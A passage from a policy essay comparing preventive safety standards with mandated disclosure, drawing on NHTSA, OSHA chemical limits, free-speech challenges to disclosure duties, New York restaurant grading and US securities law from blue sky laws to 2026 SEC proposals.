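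In the meantime NHTSA has relied partly on persuasion. It urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, as Law360 reported in *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Mishaps seem to have prompted the new rulemaking, so it would be a case of escalation if a standard results. Whether the mandatory reports contributed is less clear, since many driverless-car incidents also make the news.

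### Workplace chemicals

OSHA's exposure limits show how much a court can demand of a preventive standard. In its first two years, the agency could adopt existing standards without the usual procedure. In 1971 it adopted about 400 limits this way, mostly from a list that a professional association had published in 1968, and few have changed since.

OSHA tried to update its workplace exposure limits all at once in 1989, in a rule covering 428 substances. It tightened 212 limits and added 164. It left another 51 unchanged and raised one (OSHA 1993). It reviewed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms. It estimated that over 4.5 million workers were exposed above the applicable limits, and that compliance would prevent an average of 683 deaths a year.

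Industry groups and unions sued. Some companies complained that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule, while the unions thought some limits were too weak and wanted exposure monitoring and medical checks. The two sides together challenged only 23 of the limits, but the Eleventh Circuit (1992), a federal appeals court, struck down all 428. It held that OSHA had not adequately explained the risk from each substance or why it had chosen each limit. The court also objected that OSHA had assessed whether broad sectors could afford and technically meet the limits, which could miss particular industries that would struggle to comply.

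Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation and one of the groups that had sued, told the Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She thought the court should have left the unchallenged limits in force. Instead, the decision restored the 1971 limits.

OSHA tried again in 1995 with a smaller group. It identified 60 priority substances, narrowed them to 20 and then to seven, and spent several years analysing those seven before deciding not to propose any rule. For some of the seven, exposure had already fallen or companies had introduced controls voluntarily. For others, the analysis would have taken too much of the agency's resources.

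By contrast, unions and several states sued over OSHA's 1983 hazard communication rule because it covered only manufacturing. The rule requires chemical manufacturers to assess the dangers of their products and supply labels and safety data sheets, and it requires employers to inform and train their workers about hazardous chemicals. In 1985 a federal appeals court told OSHA to extend the rule to other industries or explain why it could not, and OSHA extended it in 1987.

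Employers then challenged the extension, and the court upheld it in 1988, accepting a general finding of significant risk as enough for an information rule. The court had already reasoned in the earlier case that poor communication about chemicals is itself a hazard. OSHA could therefore defend one rule for thousands of chemicals across many industries with a single broad finding, while the 1989 limits needed separate support for each substance and evidence for each affected industry.

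The White House budget office did resist the information rule, using the paperwork law to reject parts of it, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the law did not cover duties to inform third parties such as workers. Congress changed the law in 1995 so that the office could review such duties.

Labels inform workers about a chemical but don't limit their exposure to it, so a worker can read an accurate label and still breathe a concentration that is legal only because the limit dates from 1968. The court rejected OSHA's newer exposure limits for reasons unrelated to its information rule, but their failure made alternatives more attractive. In 2014, OSHA asked the public about other ways to manage chemicals, and its list included hazard communication.

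### Whether procedure really slows rulemaking

Legal scholars use the term "ossification" for the idea that courts, analysis and review have made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies avoid it. Case studies of NHTSA and OSHA support the idea, but rulemaking may be unusually difficult at these agencies.

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) tested whether procedural constraints slow rulemaking, using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that agencies could issue large numbers of rules fairly quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed up some rules, although this effect weakened or reversed as a proposal aged. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found mixed and relatively weak evidence that procedural delay was a serious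 or widespread problem.

Earlier work also casts doubt on the theory. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules that found almost no relationship between White House review and how long a rule took.

The law professor Richard Pierce objected to the 2012 study's choice of rules, the periods it covered and its standard for excessive delay. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* proposes judging ossification by the views of people who know the agencies' work, many of whom consider it a serious problem. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than measured delays, since experts may remember the worst cases best.

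Pierce's objections to the data are stronger. Studies of duration usually measure from the date an agency publishes its proposal, and OSHA notes that much of the work on a health standard comes before that. Its attempt to revise limits, which began in 1995, lasted several years and never reached a proposal, so it would not appear in such data. A count that includes every federal rule also gives a routine amendment the same weight as a standard that changes how an industry operates.

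*Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013) challenges the account that court decisions slowed rulemaking at NHTSA. The agency's car safety rules grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002. Federal standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car in 1968–1978 and $760 in 1991–2001, in constant dollars. Coglianese also noted that recall totals include many recalls that manufacturers start on their own. To the extent that rulemaking did slow, he thought a maturing programme, weaker public support and budget changes were more plausible causes than court decisions.

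Mashaw and Harfst replied that page counts and costs obscure what the rules required. Almost all the increase in cost per car between the 1974 and 2001 models came from two upgrades, one for airbags and one for side impacts. When Congress required airbags for both front seats in 1991, carmakers were already planning them for most of their cars. Of the 59 standards that NHTSA examined in 2004, 50 had a negligible effect or no measurable effect on the cost or weight of passenger cars.

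They also argue that courts can matter even when companies rarely sue, because an agency that has learned to issue rules companies accept will seldom end up in court. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both frequent lawsuits and a lack of them can count as evidence for it.

The figures on both sides are compatible if most federal rules move at a reasonable pace while the few that would force an industry to develop new technology face much greater obstacles. Even for those few, the courts are only part of the explanation. Mashaw and Harfst describe more than enough causes to explain the lull from 1987 to 2002. Presidents delayed rules and appointed officials unenthusiastic about them, and Representative John Dingell, a powerful committee chairman, blocked legislation to revive rulemaking. Procedure still mattered because it slowed rules so much that an agency could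 rarely finish one within a single presidential term, and a new administration could easily cancel those still pending.

### Free-speech limits on disclosure duties

Disclosure duties can raise a legal problem that a rule requiring a machine guard does not, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being made to speak. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court said that the government may require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the duty is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. Other compelled statements usually face a stricter test.

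In 2014, a federal appeals court struck down part of the Securities and Exchange Commission's conflict-minerals rule. Congress had told the commission in 2010 to make companies investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court rejected a requirement that some companies state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free", objecting that it made a company "confess blood on its hands". It confirmed its decision in 2015, but the duties to investigate and file a report remained in force. In another 2014 case, the same court upheld labels that gave plainer facts, the countries where meat animals were born, raised and slaughtered.

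Courts have since applied similar reasoning to online platforms. In 2024 the appeals court for the western states blocked part of a California law that required large social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court considered these reports compelled opinions on controversial subjects, and California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the requirement. The same court also blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children, even though the assessments would go only to the state, on request.

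Rulings on AI are fewer and mixed. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election content that, among other things, required prominent labels on AI-made parody. But in March 2026 another federal judge in California refused to suspend a law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. The developer xAI had argued that the law compelled its speech and exposed its trade secrets.

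These cases suggest that a duty to report facts, such as the date of a crash and the injuries it caused, is more likely to survive a court challenge than a duty to publish a judgement about one's own product. Frontier AI reporting duties can require either. A cautious legislature may therefore decide not to require the developer's assessment of the danger, which could be the most useful part of a report.

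## Disclosure is politically easier to enact

Legislators often choose disclosure even though they could write a preventive standard into a statute and avoid most of the procedure that slows agencies down. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) attribute this choice to the pressures on lawmakers and argue that the same pressures keep disclosure popular even when it does not work.

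### From a crisis to a disclosure duty

The process often begins with what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call a "trouble story", such as a family that lost its home or a patient who died. The story angers voters, and lawmakers want to prevent the next case. But one case is a poor guide to how common the problem is. Lawmakers also feel pressure only to regulate, because voters can see the victim but not the people who will pay for a new rule.

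With hindsight, a missing piece of information often seems to explain the harm. Rena Truman's doctor repeatedly urged her to have a Pap smear, a screening test for cervical cancer, but did not spell out the danger of going without it. She did not have the test and died of the disease. One appeal judge had no doubt that she would have taken the $6 test had she known it could save her life, and the California Supreme Court apparently agreed. Ben-Shahar and Schneider use the case to show how easy disclosure looks once the outcome is known.

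Disclosure also seems to need almost no public money, and its visible cost falls on the firm already blamed for the trouble that prompted the rule.

Disclosure duties appeal to opposing political camps. Supporters of free markets can accept them because they leave prices and quality alone, while supporters of consumer protection like them because they restrain the stronger party and help people decide for themselves. The Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to state their interest rates and fees, by 92 votes to none.

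Finally, firms oppose disclosure duties less than preventive standards. A lender that must disclose its interest rate, for example, can still charge that rate. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that firms rarely dare to resist disclosure duties vigorously and prefer them to harsher rules.

A lopsided final vote for a disclosure law is weak evidence of whether firms opposed it earlier, because opponents can water down a bill before it reaches the floor. In *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure laws have to overcome strong interests in secrecy, and that a crisis gives legislators only a brief chance to do so. Many of the laws they studied passed as last-ditch compromises or as late additions to larger bills. Few people noticed the 1986 duty to publish toxic releases when Congress adopted it.

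Both accounts can be right if firms' resistance depends on what they must reveal. Borrowers already expect to pay interest, whereas a list of a factory's toxic releases can turn its neighbours against it. Legislators would then find it easiest to pass the duties that embarrass firms least, and those duties probably also change firms' behaviour least.

### Who takes the blame

A legislator who votes for a disclosure duty can claim to have acted on a harm. If the harm happens again, the firm can say that it warned the victim, who went ahead anyway.

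The law professor Lauren Willis, writing in The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease*, objects that American law turns this reply into a legal defence. Warnings can protect a firm from liability for a defective product, and fine print can bind customers to fees they did not understand. Willis's main example is the "yo-yo" car sale, in which a dealer takes the buyer's old car and hands over a new one before any lender has approved the loan. The dealer can later cancel the sale or push the buyer, who no longer has the old car, into a more expensive loan. A clearer contract would not prevent this, and Willis would change the law so that people cannot sign away their rights in this way.

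Legislators who create a duty to report to a regulator can still say that they acted, but the agency becomes answerable for every warning it receives. After the Potomac collision, for example, investigators criticised the FAA for neglecting its near-miss data. The risk of blame gives an agency a reason to act on the reports, but also a reason not to want too many of them.

### Why failure does not reduce the number of duties

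Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They argue that these laws regularly fail because success depends on a long series of unlikely steps. Lawmakers must identify a real problem, choose disclosure only where it suits the problem, pick the right facts and describe them clearly. Firms must then interpret the duty, collect the data and present it well, and people must read, understand and use the information. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite evidence of failures at each stage. In one study of 200 patients, only 22 percent could use a nutrition label to work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread.

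In their account, evidence of failure rarely leads to repeal because supporters can always conclude that the disclosure should have been fuller, clearer or earlier. Decades of mandatory mortgage disclosures did not prevent the American subprime crisis. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring, among other things, that lenders disclose a new version of the annual percentage rate three days before the deal.

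Each new trouble story also reveals a fact missing from the existing form, and nobody can prove that including it would help no one. Asking the public does not set a clear limit either, because many people want to be told everything. In one large study, 76 percent of patients said they would want to hear of any adverse effect of a treatment, however rare.

Lawmakers also consider each duty separately. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, compares people's attention to a common pasture that each new disclosure depletes a little. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a simpler mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests, but borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they complete a purchase, and no agency has the authority to reduce that number.

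Restaurant grading is a partial exception to this pattern. The US Public Health Service put letter grades in its model food code in 1940, and by one estimate about 400 American cities used them in 1951. Public health experts came to doubt that grades did any good, and the FDA dropped them from the model code in 1976. Officials can therefore abandon a disclosure scheme. But cities and counties later took up grading again, and by 2012 it was a standard example of disclosure that works.

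### What would count as success

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85 percent of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, including the point that disclosure can give lawmakers an excuse to avoid harder choices. But Craswell objects that they never say what a successful disclosure would look like. Every scheme fails if success means that everybody understands the information.

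The right test of a disclosure rule depends on its purpose. Craswell calls a disclosure "static" if it is meant to help buyers choose among existing products, and "dynamic" if it is meant to make sellers improve what they offer. Surveys of what buyers understand can test the static purpose but are little help in testing the dynamic one. Before Congress required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing already advertised their fat content. Once high-fat dressings had to disclose theirs too, they lost market share. That could happen even if most shoppers could not do the arithmetic on a nutrition label.

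Craswell's economic model shows why buyers' limited understanding can still have some value. Let s be the probability that a product has no defect, C(s) the cost of making each unit that safe, and L the buyer's loss from a defect. Sellers should add safety until the cost of a further improvement equals the loss it prevents, or C′(s) = L. In a competitive market they stop at C′(s) = R × L, where R is how much buyers' estimate of s changes for each unit change in s. If a defect costs the buyer $1,000 and buyers' estimate changes only a fifth as much as s does, sellers will invest in safety as if a defect cost $200. This is far too little, but if R were zero, they would have no reason to invest at all.

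A preventive standard could require the right level of s if the regulator knew C and L. Craswell points out that many obstacles to good disclosure are also obstacles to good standards. For example, lawmakers reacting to an unrepresentative tragedy can write a bad safety rule as easily as a bad disclosure rule. Information overload doesn't weaken standards in the same way, because they protect even people who read nothing.

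Officials sometimes compare disclosure with preventive standards and reject disclosure. In the 1980s the US Federal Trade Commission considered making lenders disclose how they collect debts. It expected that lenders would not compete on collection practices, because a lender known for leniency would attract the borrowers most likely to default, so it banned the worst practices instead.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat disclosure as a failed form of regulation, but Willis makes the more basic objection that it is "a fig leaf for not regulating". In Willis's view, the law lets firms wear people down with complicated and risky choices, and removing the forms would leave those choices in place. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that nothing necessarily needs to replace disclosure, and that after dropping it lawmakers should ask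 which problems really need regulation.

This disagreement bears on whether disclosure displaces stronger regulation. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure drives out better regulation, and Willis accepts that legislators use it to pretend they have solved a problem and move on. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review, who defends disclosure, concedes that it is often a compromise that leaves more effective strategies unconsidered. But if weak regulation is the underlying problem, as Willis argues, many of these legislators would have done nothing without disclosure, and abolishing it would not produce a standard. Neither side counts the cases in which lawmakers dropped a workable standard, so these writers' agreement is informed opinion rather than a measurement. Experiments on whether weak measures reduce support for strong ones test only part of the displacement claim.

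### What grading cost New York

In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) tested the belief that disclosure is cheap by analysing more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten American jurisdictions, five of which issued grades. Restaurant grading should have been a favourable case. Fung and colleagues had rated it among the most effective schemes they studied, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider had treated it as an exception to their general verdict against disclosure.

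In San Diego nearly every restaurant received an A, so the grades gave diners almost no basis for choosing. New York City, which introduced grades in July 2010, had a wider spread. Its inspectors add points for each violation. A restaurant with fewer than 14 points gets an A, one with 14 to 27 a B, and one with 28 or more a C.

The city made the scheme easier for restaurants to accept. A restaurant that missed an A at its first inspection received a second full inspection about a month later, and only the second score decided its grade. If it missed again, it could post a "grade pending" card until a tribunal heard its case.

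These concessions took up inspectors' time. Under the old system, inspectors made follow-up visits mainly to restaurants that had scored 28 points or more, returning every 15 to 45 days until the restaurant complied. Such visits made up 8 to 15 percent of all inspections before grading and less than 5 percent afterwards. But second inspections multiplied. About two in three first inspections led to one, and 58 percent of these second inspections went to restaurants that had first scored in the B range. Every 1,000 first inspections therefore produced nearly 400 extra full inspections of B-range restaurants, which the old system would seldom have revisited so soon.

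Appeals against grades also flooded the city's administrative judges, according to Stanford RegLab, a research group on regulation. The group estimates compliance costs for other disclosure schemes, including more than $15.4 billion a year for American physician practices to report on the quality of their care.

Ho found little evidence of benefits. Restaurant complaints to the city's telephone line did not drop, and internet searches for "food poisoning" did not fall relative to nearby areas without grades. These are rough indicators, and Ho did not examine hospital admissions, the measure used in the well-known finding that grading in Los Angeles County cut serious foodborne illness by 20 percent.

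The grades carried little information. A restaurant that scored in the A range at one initial inspection had a 37 percent chance of doing so at the next initial inspection, compared with 20 percent for a restaurant that had scored in the C range. Inspectors also appeared to avoid scores just above the cutoff for an A. Before grading, 1,424 inspections ended in 13 points and 1,784 in 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended in 13 points and 1,416 in 14. Ho suggests that inspectors may have wanted to avoid second visits to restaurants they considered safe enough.

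Ho lists several reasons for caution about the shift in inspectors' time. The city planned to hire twenty more inspectors when grading began, which may have offset some of the loss. It also shortened the wait before the next full inspection of the worst restaurants, though the wait was still 90 to 150 days. And if the scores are as unreliable as they seem, B-range restaurants may not be much cleaner than C-range ones. The data are good evidence that inspectors' work moved away from the lowest-scoring restaurants, but much weaker evidence that diners became less safe as a result.

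New York's hygiene code stayed in force throughout. A disclosure duty can therefore weaken a preventive standard by taking up the time of the staff who enforce it, even if the standard's text does not change. Searching statutes and withdrawn proposals would miss this effect, which shows up only in inspection records and budgets.

Craswell draws a narrower lesson from the same study. Low pay, complicated score sheets and reports of bribery would undermine a stricter rule too. If the city closed every restaurant that failed to get an A, the same unreliable scores would close some clean kitchens and leave some dirty ones open. Ho's findings suggest that New York's grades were worse than no grades, but they do not show that closures would have worked better. The diversion of inspectors also depends partly on where officials set the cutoff, because restaurants will contest any cutoff that costs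 them customers, and grading created a new one among relatively clean restaurants.

### Capture or avoidance of conflict

An industry that obtains concessions like New York's may have captured its regulator, meaning that officials have come to serve the industry's interests. Money, the hope of a later job or dependence on the industry's expertise can all cause this. But officials may also choose a milder rule to avoid the fight they expect a standard to cause, even if no firm has asked for that rule. Both explanations predict a disclosure duty and no standard, so it is impossible to tell them apart from the outcome alone.

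The drafting history is more revealing. Capture is more likely if an industry association wrote the disclosure duty, or offered it only once a standard looked likely to pass. Conflict avoidance fits better if officials never drafted a standard and firms opposed the disclosure duty as well. Concessions are also evidence, because a captured agency gives way mainly to industry, while one that dislikes conflict should also give way to unions or consumer groups when they put up a fight.

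Comparing places would give stronger evidence than any single history. Capture should be most common where a concentrated industry faces disorganised critics, and avoidance where both sides are strong, because a standard would cause the worst fight there. Researchers could compare the rules that similar cities or states adopt with records of meetings, donations and officials' later careers.

The available evidence on New York's restaurant grading suggests compromise more than capture. The mayor promoted grading as part of a push for open government, and the state restaurant association objected to the full second inspections because Los Angeles rechecked only the violations already cited. In a non-random survey for the city council in 2012, 66 percent of restaurateurs rated the system "poor". A health department captured by the industry would be unlikely to introduce such a system. Restaurants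 may still have shaped the details, but only records of the negotiations could show how.

Capture and avoidance also call for different remedies. Limits on donations and on officials' later employment address capture, but do little about officials who want to avoid conflict. A statute that orders an agency to issue a standard by a fixed date, like the one Congress passed for rear-view cameras, is more useful against avoidance because it takes the choice away from officials who would rather not make it.

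## Securities law chose disclosure over official review of investments

Securities law is a rare case in which legislators considered a preventive rule and chose disclosure instead. By 1933 nearly every American state had a law meant to keep fraudulent securities off the market, and many let officials refuse an offering they thought unsound. The first draft of the federal Securities Act would have given a federal agency a similar power. The Act that Congress passed requires companies to describe their securities accurately but lets them sell bad investments.

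### State officials as judges of investments

Kansas passed the first of the state laws in 1911, after its banking commissioner, J. N. Dolley, claimed that swindlers were selling worthless securities to widows. They became known as "blue sky" laws, after schemes backed by nothing more than a patch of sky. Agrawal (2013), in *The impact of investor protection law on corporate policy and performance*, describes a typical one. Before selling securities in the state, a company had to give officials its financial history and a list of its directors and properties. Officials could ask how it would spend the money, and could audit the company or inspect its property at the company's expense. If they were satisfied, they issued a permit.

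The Kansas commissioner could refuse a permit even if the company had not lied, because its terms were unfair to investors or because it did not promise them a fair return. This power, called merit review, is a form of approval before sale. The Supreme Court upheld blue sky laws in 1917, and by 1931 every state except Nevada had one, though some were much weaker than the Kansas law. Each state could police only sales within its borders, but promoters worked across state lines.

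Louis Brandeis had meanwhile argued for disclosure, mainly so that investors would know how much of their money went to the bankers who sold an issue. He thought securities law should work like the food law of 1906, which required sellers to disclose ingredients and left the choice to the buyer. It should not fix the bankers' profits or stop people from making bad bargains.

### How the 1933 bill lost its power over unsound offerings

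By 1932 the value of shares on the New York Stock Exchange had fallen by 83 percent, and congressional hearings had revealed inflated earnings and secret deals at the largest banks. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for a law on the sale of securities. He warned that the federal government should do nothing that looked like a guarantee that an investment was sound.

The first bill, written by Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, went further. It would have let the commission revoke an offering's registration if the company was in unsound condition or its business did not rest on sound principles. The commission could also have revoked registration for false information or for advertisements that did not match the filing. NAB Reports, a broadcasters' trade bulletin, pointed out that British law had no such power.

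The bill alarmed investment bankers and also dissatisfied Sam Rayburn, the chairman of the House committee. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to Roosevelt, brought in three younger lawyers, James Landis, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran, who wrote a new version based on the British model. Under their version, the commission could stop an offering only if the registration statement was untrue or incomplete. The Act also made it illegal to tell buyers that the commission had approved an investment.

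Roosevelt had ruled out an official seal of approval before there was a bill for the bankers to fight, so lobbying does not fully explain the change. Industry pressure is easier to see in the exemptions. According to *Eighteen Major Cases*, the appendix to *Full Disclosure*, the disclosure requirements left out banks, railroads and many other companies to win support. Frankfurter called the Act a "modest first installment".

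William O. Douglas, then a Yale law professor and later chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thought the Securities Act of 1933 was the wrong step. In *Protecting the Investor*, Douglas (1934) argued that people who needed guidance would get "small comfort" from balance sheets and contracts, because most lacked the training to use them and others cared only about a quick profit. He also thought the Act was hardest on the wrong companies. A large, established business had to compress many complicated facts into its registration statement. A gold mine venture, a holding company or an investment trust (a company that exists to hold other companies' securities) had little to describe and could register honestly and easily, yet these had produced many of the scandals of the 1920s.

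Douglas wanted control over which securities reached the market. He wanted each industry to approve or reject its members' issues, under government supervision, through the codes of conduct that the New Deal was then setting up. He saw a precedent in the Capital Issues Committee, which had screened new securities during the First World War. Landis drew on the same history to defend the Act in *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, because the committee's work had led to an earlier bill much like it.

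Douglas also feared that strictly enforcing the Act, or amending it piecemeal, would "merely delay or postpone" real control unless Congress was already working towards something stronger. Federal merit review of ordinary companies did not follow, which fits his prediction. But his scheme relied on the industry codes, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1935 for reasons unrelated to securities. Douglas also admitted that a federal bureau judging every kind of business would be larger and more complex than any the country had known. The 1933 Act may have made merit review less likely, but merit review had serious problems of its own.

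### How a filing protects people who never read it

A company that wants to sell securities to the public files a registration statement with the SEC, which took over this role from the Federal Trade Commission in 1934. The statement describes the business, its risks, its lawsuits and its executives' pay, and includes audited accounts and the managers' explanation of the results. SEC staff may review the filing and ask for corrections, but they do not judge whether the investment is good. The company gives buyers the main part of the statement, called the prospectus. After that it files an annual report and, under the rules in force in late 2026, three quarterly reports each year. It must also report certain major events within days, and since 2023 these have included serious cyber incidents.

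Few savers read these disclosures, so they depend on the price that professional traders set. Suppose a share trades at $50 and a quarterly report reveals that the company has lost a customer, which makes the share worth about $40. Traders who have read the report sell until the price is close to $40. A saver who buys the next morning pays about $40, even without knowing about the report. If the company had hidden the news, the saver would have paid $50 and lost about $10 when the truth came out. Douglas described this mechanism in 1934 but limited it to cases where "there is a broad market".

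The price protects the saver from overpaying, given what the experts know, but it does not make the company sound or help people who already held the share at $50.

This system depends on truthful filings. If a registration statement contains a serious misstatement or omission, buyers can recover their losses from the company, its directors, and the banks and accountants involved, without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, but the others can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

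The threat of lawsuits seems to matter more than the lawsuits themselves. According to Time, businessmen protested in 1933 that nobody could risk issuing securities under the Act's liability rules, but the first such case came six years later. Douglas had already concluded that deterrence was the Act's chief virtue, because few investors will spend a thousand dollars to recover a thousand. He also expected people with substantial assets to avoid the risk and leave the work to others with no money to lose, an early description of the judgment-proof defendant. Congress softened the liability rules in 1934.

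Expert readers can fail when the firms they are reading about also pay them. In 2001 the energy trader Enron collapsed after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor also sold it consulting services, and ten large investment firms later settled charges that they had let their banking business influence their analysts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which strengthened disclosure, limited the consulting work that auditors may do for the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect and fine auditors. The new rules for auditors were preventive, but they did not regulate the investments themselves.

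### What the studies found

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the first well-known test of the law's effects in 1964. He compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955, tracking their prices relative to the market for five years. Buyers in both periods lost about a fifth relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did better in some of the following years, but Stigler judged that the SEC had done little for buyers. The comparison is weak because much besides the law changed in the quarter century between the two groups. Stigler also found that returns varied less among the later issues, which could mean that the Act had kept out some of the worst offerings, or that fewer risky new companies tried to raise money.

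George Benston's 1973 study tested whether the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gave investors valuable new information. The law made companies on the New York Stock Exchange publish their sales figures, which about 62 percent of those he studied already did. If the new information was valuable, the shares of the other 38 percent should have reacted differently when the law arrived, but Benston found no meaningful difference. Almost all the companies were already publishing their profits, however, so the test covers only one extra disclosure at companies that an exchange had supervised for years. It would also miss any benefit that reached both groups, such as greater public trust in the market.

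The most persuasive evidence for mandatory disclosure comes from smaller companies. Until 1964, companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers and not on an exchange, were exempt from most of the continuing disclosure duties. Congress then extended the duties to the larger of these companies. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared their share price movements with those of similar companies that the change did not affect. The companies with the most new information to reveal gained about 3.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the first proposal until the law took effect, they gained an extra 11.5 to 22.1 percent.

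The longer window is less reliable, since other news could have moved the prices over so many months. Some of the gain may also have been a transfer from insiders who could no longer exploit outside shareholders. That would still benefit the investors the law was meant to protect, but it would benefit society as a whole less. The 1964 law also introduced rules on shareholder votes and insiders' short-term trading profits along with the reports, so the study measures their combined effect.

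Agrawal's study bears most directly on the choice between disclosure and official review. States passed their blue sky laws at different times, so Agrawal could compare mining companies in states that had just passed one with mining companies elsewhere. After a law passed, companies raised their dividends by 6.2 to 13 percent and their outstanding equity by 10 to 13.7 percent. Their assets grew by at least 19 percent and their market value by at least 21.7 percent. Michigan and West Virginia provide a check on these findings, because federal courts struck down their 1913 laws and companies there changed only after new laws passed in 1915.

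These results may not be due to merit review, because almost every state law combined approval before sale with a right to recover money lost to fraud. Only Maine's law left out the approval. Mining companies in Maine showed effects about as large as those elsewhere, so Agrawal concludes that the ban on fraud mattered more than official screening. One state is weak evidence for that conclusion. Agrawal also grouped companies by where they were located, while the laws governed sales within a state, so a Maine company selling shares in Massachusetts would have faced officials there. Still, no study in this group shows that merit review adds much to honest disclosure backed by liability.

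### The 1996 law that ended most state review

The 1933 Act left state law in place, so for six decades a state could block an offering that had satisfied the SEC. In December 1980 Massachusetts stopped the sale of Apple's first public shares to its residents because it considered them too risky. Critics of merit review have cited the case ever since. One mistake is little evidence of how often officials were right, but it shows that merit review required them to predict how a company's shares would perform.

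Congress pre-empted most state review of securities offerings in the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. States may no longer review or block offerings of "covered securities", which include shares listed on the main national exchanges and shares in mutual funds. They can still prosecute fraud and collect fees. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, stresses that the Act left state review intact for other offerings, including unlisted ones that sellers often promote to ordinary savers. Most states had already exempted the largest exchange-listed companies, so the Act changed practice less than it changed the law.

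This is a clearer case of displacement than 1933. State merit review came before federal disclosure, which later supplied the reason for removing it. The argument was that state review duplicated federal regulation, and industry groups still make it. In a 2026 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations wrote that a second layer of state review can add cost and delay to offerings that a full federal regime already covers. The argument is fairly strong for listed companies, because expert readers set their market price and the exchanges impose their own listing standards.

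Unlisted offerings have neither. Among them, real estate investment trusts and business development companies, which lend to or invest in smaller firms, have faced extensive state review, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, reports that such funds have had to write state regulators' positions into their charters before they could sell shares. Merit review here works more as a set of minimum contract terms than as a judgment of the investment.

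In May 2026 the SEC proposed to end this too, by treating every security sold in a federally registered offering as covered. NASAA objects that the SEC's disclosure review alone cannot protect buyers of unlisted offerings. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, notes that the SEC concedes in its own economic analysis that the change "may remove an additional layer of investor protection". PIABA cites iCap, a real estate group in Washington State that went bankrupt in 2023. The SEC had cleared an offering of notes by an iCap affiliate, but state examiners prevented its registration in Washington. The case shows that state and SEC examiners look for different things, but a single case cannot show how many bad offerings state review stops or how many good ones it delays.

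### Where Congress did set limits

Within seven years of the Securities Act, Congress had gone beyond disclosure and set substantive limits on two of the businesses Douglas had picked out. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 let the SEC break up sprawling groups of gas and electricity companies and required its approval for many of their securities, which amounted to federal merit review for one industry. The act lasted until 2005. The Investment Company Act of 1940 regulated investment trusts, after a long SEC study of their abuses.

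The 1940 Act still governs mutual funds. A fund that borrows from a bank must hold assets worth at least three times the debt. It must pay investors within seven days when they redeem their shares, and it generally cannot trade with its own managers unless the SEC allows it. A manufacturer, by contrast, can borrow as much as its lenders permit and still sell shares, as long as it tells buyers about the debt. The stricter rules for funds make sense because a fund is mostly a pool of investors' cash and securities, which a dishonest manager can move before any report is due.

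Banks face the tightest limits. A bank needs official permission to open and must fund at least 4.5 percent of its risk-adjusted assets with shareholders' money. Disclosure alone would work badly for banks. Depositors with government insurance have no reason to read a bank's accounts. Uninsured depositors do, but if they read bad news and all withdraw at once, the disclosure may cause the bank to fail, and the failure can spread to other banks and harm people who never dealt with the failed bank.

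Disclosure rules for ordinary companies did not prevent stricter rules for funds, utilities and banks. Douglas's fear came true only in part, mainly for companies whose shareholders bear most of the loss when an investment fails.

### The SEC cuts back its own disclosure rules

In December 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, set out a plan to persuade more companies to go public. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Chairman Seeks Significant Reforms to Ease Path to the Public Markets* lists the plan's aims as reducing disclosure, making shareholder meetings less political and changing securities lawsuits. The SEC had already weakened the threat of lawsuits in September 2025, when it announced that it would no longer delay an offering because the company's rules forced shareholders into private arbitration.

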